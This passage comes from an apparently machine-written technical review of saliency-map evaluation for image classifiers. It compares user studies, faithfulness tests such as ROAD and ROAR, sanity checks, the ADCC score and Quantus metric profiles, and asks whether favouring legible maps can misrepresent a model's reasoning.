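In the husky task, methods whose maps made smaller JPEG files were more useful, and the method with the simplest maps was the most useful. The result was inconclusive for the leaves, and no method was useful for the foxes. Smooth, coarse maps compress well, but they also suit a classifier that relies on the background. A correlation across six methods cannot show whether people in the husky task benefited from the maps' simplicity or from how well they suited the classifier.

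Kares and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2025. They analyzed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw only one kind of map. One group saw maps from Grad-CAM, and another saw maps from LIME, which marks whole segments of the image. The third saw maps from Guided Backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients and produces something like an edge drawing.

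For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with their saliency maps and estimated what percentage of the class a ResNet50 would classify correctly. They then judged whether the model would be right about each of six more images. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction and trust on five-point scales.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
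| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Sparseness | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Entropy of shares | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The Grad-CAM group estimated the model's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, and made significantly better predictions about single images than the LIME group. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures. User ratings, user performance and the mathematical measures therefore led to different conclusions about the methods. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had expected Guided Backpropagation to do best with users because they thought people perceive edges more readily than surfaces.

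Grad-CAM's advantage was small and may have come partly from how the maps were displayed. Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible photograph and LIME maps over a faint one, while Guided Backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them, though every group also saw the original photographs above the maps. No group worked without maps, so the study cannot show whether any of the methods helped.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether people did better with maps that scored well on the formulas. They treat low Sparseness as a sign of a concise map, but if Sparseness in the Quantus toolkit they used is the Gini index, high values indicate a concise map. Their averages suggest this, because Guided Backpropagation has both the highest Sparseness and the lowest entropy, and low entropy also indicates a concise map. If so, Guided Backpropagation leads on five of the seven measures, and Grad-CAM,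 the method users performed best with, has the least concise maps on both measures of complexity.

The correction also changes how to interpret the results within each group. In the Guided Backpropagation group, people's estimates were closer to the truth for classes with more concentrated maps. Their error was about 4.6 points smaller for each 0.1 rise in Sparseness, and it was also smaller when entropy was lower. In the LIME group, the error was 1.3 points smaller for the same rise in Sparseness. With the index read the other way, these Sparseness results are what a supporter of simple maps would predict, though Kares and colleagues call them unexpected. Only the Grad-CAM group did better with less concentrated maps, and this was significant only for entropy. Kares and colleagues warn that developers may have to choose between low complexity and human understanding, but with the correction,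 that warning rests mainly on the Grad-CAM entropy result.

The evidence for the link is still weaker than the statistics suggest. Everyone in a group saw the same 12 classes, so each formula produced only 12 different values per group. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. If some classes were easier to judge for an unrelated reason, and their maps happened to be concentrated, the analysis would show the same link.

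### Recognising a picture from its marked parts

Another way to test a map is to hide everything it does not mark. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues blacked out all but the most important 5% of each photograph. Participants read the name of a class, such as "lighthouse", then saw what remained of a photograph and pressed a key to say whether the two matched.

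Two sets of parts came from a ResNet, one through Grad-CAM and the other through XRAI, which divides a photograph into regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients attributions. The other two sets came from 25 people in an earlier study. One showed where they had looked, and the other showed the areas they had outlined by hand. The table gives the error rates from the second experiment, in which 24 people had to distinguish similar classes, such as lighthouses and windmills.

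| Photographs | Human gaze | Human outlines | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Landscapes | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |

Grad-CAM was worse than XRAI for objects but much better for indoor scenes. In the photographs, Grad-CAM often showed the base of a lighthouse and left the top hidden, but in dining rooms it tended to show the dishes on the table. XRAI often showed a window or a dark computer screen, which could be hard to identify without its surroundings. Both methods produce connected regions, and all the parts had the same area, so the difference probably depended more on what the parts contained than on how compact they were.

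The human parts give more direct evidence about clustering. In indoor scenes and landscapes, the gaze parts were separate blobs spread widely across the photograph, while the outlined parts were less fragmented. MST-C would probably score the scattered blobs much lower because their convex hull is large, but people made about as many errors with the gaze parts as with the outlined parts. Müller and colleagues conclude that people pay little attention to such details as long as they can see the relevant content.

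That conclusion may not extend to speckle, since each blob was large enough to show a recognisable piece of the scene. Müller and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lu and colleagues in which people classified images more accurately from connected regions than from pixelated ones. Breaking a region into a few large pieces may therefore do little harm, even though breaking it into single pixels makes images harder to classify. The gaze and outlined parts also overlapped but were not identical, so small differences in content could have hidden an effect of form.

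These experiments measured how well people recognised a photograph, not whether they could predict what the ResNet would do. They are therefore better evidence of whether marked areas make sense to a viewer than of whether a map helps anyone understand how a model works.

### Preference, speed and trust

In a third experiment, 32 people rated from 1 to 10 how well each part depicted its class. The ratings followed the error rates closely. Indoor scenes averaged 7.2 with Grad-CAM and 4.5 with XRAI. Kares and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference in satisfaction even where performance differed. This may be because their participants saw only one kind of map and had nothing to compare it with, while the people who rated the parts saw all four kinds.

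The students in the study by Bhusal and colleagues could also compare maps, but they never had to predict what a model would do. It is therefore unknown whether they would have learned more from the smoothed maps, which most of them preferred.

Speed also depends on the task. When people recognised photographs from their parts, they were usually faster with the parts that caused fewer errors. They took 0.98 seconds to recognise indoor scenes with Grad-CAM and 1.29 seconds with XRAI. Colin and colleagues found no such pattern for learning about a classifier. In the leaf task, the Grad-CAM group took 155 seconds on average and the plain gradient group took 213, although plain gradients were slightly more useful. These totals include more than the time people spent reading the maps.

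People can trust a model more for reasons that have little to do with how good it is. In Bhusal and colleagues' study, students gave the ordinary models an average trust rating of 2.02 and the adversarially trained ones 3.08. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal images from 90.9% to 80.5%, but made the model far more resistant to deliberately altered images. More trust could therefore be justified for some uses, but the students were judging only from the maps.

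In some studies, clear maps even led people to trust a model too much. Müller describes one in which well-placed, interpretable maps led people to agree with a model whether it was right or wrong. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, saliency maps improved physicians' diagnoses only when a disease was present, and led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients' images.

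## Weighing legibility against correctness

People may trust a clear map even when the model is wrong, so developers need a separate check on whether the map shows what the model used. They have no known correct map to compare it with, so they rely on indirect tests. Besides faithfulness tests, they use localization tests, which compare the map with the position of an object, and randomization tests, which check whether the map changes when the model's weights are scrambled.

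### Removing the marked pixels

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduced a faithfulness test called ROAD (Remove and Debias). A program removes a growing share of the pixels, starting with those with the highest attributions, and records the classifier's accuracy. If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly. The program can also start with the lowest attributions, in which case accuracy should hardly fall at first.

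A test that removes pixels has to put something in their place. Older tests used one fixed colour, which leaves a visible silhouette. To measure how much class information the silhouette carries, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the black-and-white masks of removed pixels from CIFAR-10 images. With one saliency method's masks, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on whole images. This is a problem for ROAR (Remove and Retrain), an earlier benchmark that trains a new classifier on the altered images, because the classifier can learn the classes from the shapes of the removed regions.

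ROAD fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four neighbours that share a side count for 1/6 each and the diagonal ones for 1/12 each. If some neighbours are missing too, the program solves for all the missing values together. When the program filled pixels with a fixed colour instead, removing the strongest pixels first and removing the weakest first gave almost unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods (a rank correlation of 0.01 without retraining). ROAD's filling raised the correlation to 0.58. ROAD also skips retraining, which cuts the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

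### Comparing the map with the object

Relevance Rank Accuracy is a localization measure by Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. It needs a mask that shows which pixels belong to the relevant object. If the mask contains K pixels, the program takes the K strongest attributions and calculates what share of them lies on the object:

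Relevance Rank Accuracy = (number of the K strongest pixels that lie on the object) / K

If an object covers 10,000 pixels and 7,000 of the 10,000 strongest attributions lie on it, the score is 0.7. A map of random numbers scores, on average, the fraction of the image that the object covers, so every method has a higher baseline when the object is large.

Arras and colleagues designed the measure for computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. A network answers questions about a scene, such as what material a small sphere is made of. The background is always the same plain surface, so it contains no clues. In ordinary photographs, it can. Arras and colleagues point out that some classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach because they rely on grass. A map that correctly marked the grass would get a low score. So would a correct map of the husky classifier that Colin and colleagues studied,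 because that classifier relied on snow and other backgrounds.

### What the missing correlation means

Mesgari and colleagues found no consistent correlation between MST-C and either ROAD or Relevance Rank Accuracy over 250 images, for six attribution methods on ResNet and VGG-16. They conclude that a compact map may still be unfaithful to the model or mark the wrong region.

The scores carry different information, so a high MST-C is not a sign that a map is correct.

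But the result doesn't show that MST-C measures legibility, or that the other two measure correctness, because a list of random numbers wouldn't correlate consistently with any of them either. Errors in a measure also pull its correlations towards zero, and Relevance Rank Accuracy probably contains such errors here because the images were ordinary photographs. Legibility and correctness could be related in ways these scores are too crude to detect.

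The correlations also compare maps only with others from the same method, so they don't show whether methods with smoother maps do better on ROAD. There is good evidence that they do. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred maps slightly with a filter that had no access to the classifier or the photographs. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, such a filter cannot add information about the classifier. Yet the blurred maps did better on ROAD in 78 of 81 comparisons and on ROAR in 76 of 81. Among the unblurred methods, those with smoother masks also tended to do better on ROAR. The total variation of a method's masks, a measure of their roughness, accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in its ROAR result, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

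Another of their experiments suggests why. They removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the classifier. It still reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Scattered gaps leave some of every part of the bird visible, while a rectangle can remove the whole head. Under ROAR, the rectangles would score as far better explanations, even though neither kind of mask depends on the classifier.

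Blurring may also improve a map, since it can average away specks around a region that the classifier uses, but this cannot explain the results for random rectangles. A method with smooth maps may therefore do well on both MST-C and ROAD just because of the shape of its marks, so success on both is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Clear maps of a scrambled network

The best-known evidence that a clear map can be wrong comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

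Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, no matter how much of the network was randomised. They closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any network or training. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests.

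In an Integrated Gradients map of a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of the network, but the signs of the attributions changed almost at once. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero when they kept the signs, though the maps still looked alike when they took absolute values. MST-C, Sparseness and the entropy of shares would not detect the change of sign.

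Using a simple formula does not prevent this kind of error. In Kares and colleagues' comparison, Guided Backpropagation produced more concentrated maps than Grad-CAM or LIME.

Later work has made conclusions about individual methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. They passed because their maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network.

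*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes further problems with the 2018 procedure. Taking absolute values discards information, as the bird example shows. The procedure scrambles the layers nearest the output first, so features detected by the intact lower layers still pass through the network, and even a faithful map may change little. The usual ways of comparing two maps also favour noisy methods, because two unrelated patterns of speckle have almost nothing in common, which makes the method seem very sensitive to the model. The original randomization test is therefore biased towards speckled maps, the opposite of ROAD's bias towards smooth ones.

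### Entropy before and after randomization

Hedström and colleagues avoid comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. They scramble the whole network at once and calculate how much the map's entropy rises:

score = (H_after − H_before) / H_before

H is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions, binned by value. It measures how evenly they fill the bins, which is different from the entropy of shares. If scrambling the network raises H from 2.0 to 3.0, the score is 0.5. The reasoning is that a scrambled network's output contains less information, so a map that depends on the network should look more like noise. The score therefore uses complexity to test correctness, and a map earns credit for becoming more complex when the network loses what it learned, not for being simple at the start.

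Hedström and colleagues tried the new test on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient-based methods, the reverse of the 2018 finding. Maps of random numbers correctly ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked even lower. They also checked how reliably each test responds to small and large disturbances. The new test did better than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, though many differences were small. Its best score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

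The formula itself favors methods with simple maps by giving them more room to score well. Entropy has an upper limit when the number of bins is fixed, so the entropy of a speckled map that starts at 90% of the limit can rise by at most 11%, while that of a simple map that starts at 50% can double.

The histogram also doesn't record positions. If scrambling the network moved a Grad-CAM blob from a dog to an empty corner but left its values unchanged, the explanation would be completely different, but the score would be 0. The definition allows other measures of complexity, so one that uses position could replace the histogram. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected when the network was trained on shuffled labels, and a measure of cohesion might detect that.

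### Combining the criteria in one score

Someone who has to choose a method needs a way to use several criteria together. In 2021, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, proposed a single score called ADCC for Grad-CAM and its relatives. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Average drop (D) is the share of its confidence that the classifier loses when it sees the photograph multiplied by the map, which darkens everything the map does not mark.
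- Coherency (C) is the correlation between the map and a second map, computed from that darkened photograph, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Complexity (X) is in effect the average brightness of the map.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency and the complements of the other two:

ADCC = 3 / ( 1/C + 1/(1 − X) + 1/(1 − D) )

A harmonic mean is low whenever one of its terms is low, so good scores on the other terms cannot make up for a very bad one. Poppi and colleagues demonstrate this with a fake method whose map is fully bright except for one corner pixel. The classifier sees almost the whole photograph, so the method's average drop on VGG-16 is only 0.15%, compared with 26% for Score-CAM, the best real method. An ordinary average of the three terms would give the fake method 0.67, but its ADCC is almost zero. Score-CAM's ADCC is 0.82.

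The case for a single score is that it ranks methods clearly and is hard to manipulate by choosing which measures to report. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues observe in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* that researchers often compare a new method with older ones on only a few available measures. If all researchers had to report the same combined score, they could not leave out the criteria on which their method does badly.

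The drawback is that very different faults can lead to the same score. The first two rows of the table show invented maps, and the others show Poppi and colleagues' averages for ResNet-101 over 50,000 photographs. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently.

| | Coherency | Complexity | Average drop | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small map that omits evidence | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
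| Large map that keeps evidence | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.76 |

A developer who wants to find everything a classifier relies on should prefer the second map, because the classifier loses half its confidence when given only what the first one marks. Someone who needs a quick impression might prefer the first. ADCC does not distinguish between them, and its scores for the real methods are almost as close.

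Like the simple statistics, ADCC's complexity term ignores how the marks are arranged. A developer could replace that term with MST-C, but would first have to rescale MST-C to between 0 and 1. Since MST-C scores depend on the threshold and the resolution, the weight of legibility in the combined score would depend on them too.

### Reporting each criterion separately

The Quantus toolkit sorts its measures into families, including faithfulness, robustness, randomization and complexity, and calculates each measure separately. A report can then show a profile of scores for each map, and the two tied maps have very different profiles. Readers can weight the criteria to suit their purpose.

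Stassin and colleagues tested how much the families of measures overlap. They applied 14 measures from Quantus to nine attribution methods and three dummy maps (random numbers, an edge detector and a fixed central blob), using 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from CIFAR-10. They found no significant correlation between measures from different families, which supports keeping the families apart. This support is limited because each correlation rests on only 12 rankings, and after correction for multiple comparisons only very strong correlations would count as significant.

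Within the complexity family, Sparseness and entropy ranked the methods almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 1.0. Listing both in a profile counts concentration twice without measuring how the saliency is arranged in the map. This is a reason to replace one of them with a measure that uses position.

The faithfulness measures had the opposite problem, since no two of them agreed significantly across all the networks and datasets. Their rankings often changed with the colour that replaced the removed pixels, and no measure consistently ranked all three dummies at the bottom. One measure ranked the fixed blob best on one dataset and worst on another. A profile with a single entry for faithfulness can therefore mislead as badly as a combined score.

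Agreement among measures may depend on the kind of model and data. For document models, Saifullah and colleagues found strong correlations among five faithfulness measures, a moderate correlation for a sixth, and none between two others and the rest. Listing all five measures that agree would add little, and the two outliers need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, so the ranking depends partly on the definition chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several dissimilar measures and reporting where they disagree. Song and colleagues suggest publishing total variation next to ROAR scores so that readers can see the possible bias. They also cite a 2025 framework by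 Bora and colleagues for estimating how inconsistent a saliency measure is.

On balance, a profile of separate scores is the better choice for research, because the measures are so unreliable that combining them would hide their faults. However, a profile does not settle which method to use. A team that has to pick one could set minimum scores for correctness in advance and compare legibility only among the methods that meet them. This prevents legibility from making up for poor correctness, provided the tests measure correctness well.

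### Would rewarding legibility hide how a model works?

Some models rely on evidence scattered across the image. If developers get credit for legible maps, they may turn to methods that show this evidence as one smooth region, and users would believe that the model relies on a single area. ROAD might not detect this, because it is also biased towards smooth maps.

Experiments in which a network's reasoning is known show that saliency maps can misrepresent it. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, trained networks on small black images containing combinations of a letter, a large box and a small box. They set the labels so that a network would rely on either one object or several. When a network relied on one object, most of the ten attribution methods they tested did reasonably well on average. When it relied on several, no method met even a lenient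 standard of overlap with the right objects, and maps of networks with different reasoning became hard to tell apart.

In one of these tasks, the right answer was "yes" only if both boxes were present, so a correct map must mark both. Suppose the large box measures 10 by 10 pixels, the small one 4 by 4, and 30 empty pixels lie between them in the same rows. If only the marked pixels count as salient, a map of both boxes has an MST-C 58% lower than a map of the large box alone. A developer who tuned a method for MST-C would have a reason to leave the small box out of the map, even though the network cannot answer without it.

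The usual reply is that people learn nothing from a map they can't read, however faithful it is. The husky task gives this some support, since plain gradient maps hardly helped people predict the classifier's output, while the smoother SmoothGrad maps did help.

But an unreadable map only fails to inform viewers, while a clear but wrong one can mislead them about the model. The reply also assumes that a person will look at the map. Song and colleagues note that attributions increasingly feed into automated analyses of networks, where legibility has no value and a bias towards smoothness can only do harm.

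Developers can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the attributions separate from the display. They can test the original attributions for correctness, smooth only the picture that people see, and state how much of the total attribution the visible marks contain. If the evidence is scattered, no map can be both compact and correct. A low legibility score then reflects how the model works, and viewers may learn more from a sentence such as "the classifier relies on texture across the whole image" than from any heatmap.
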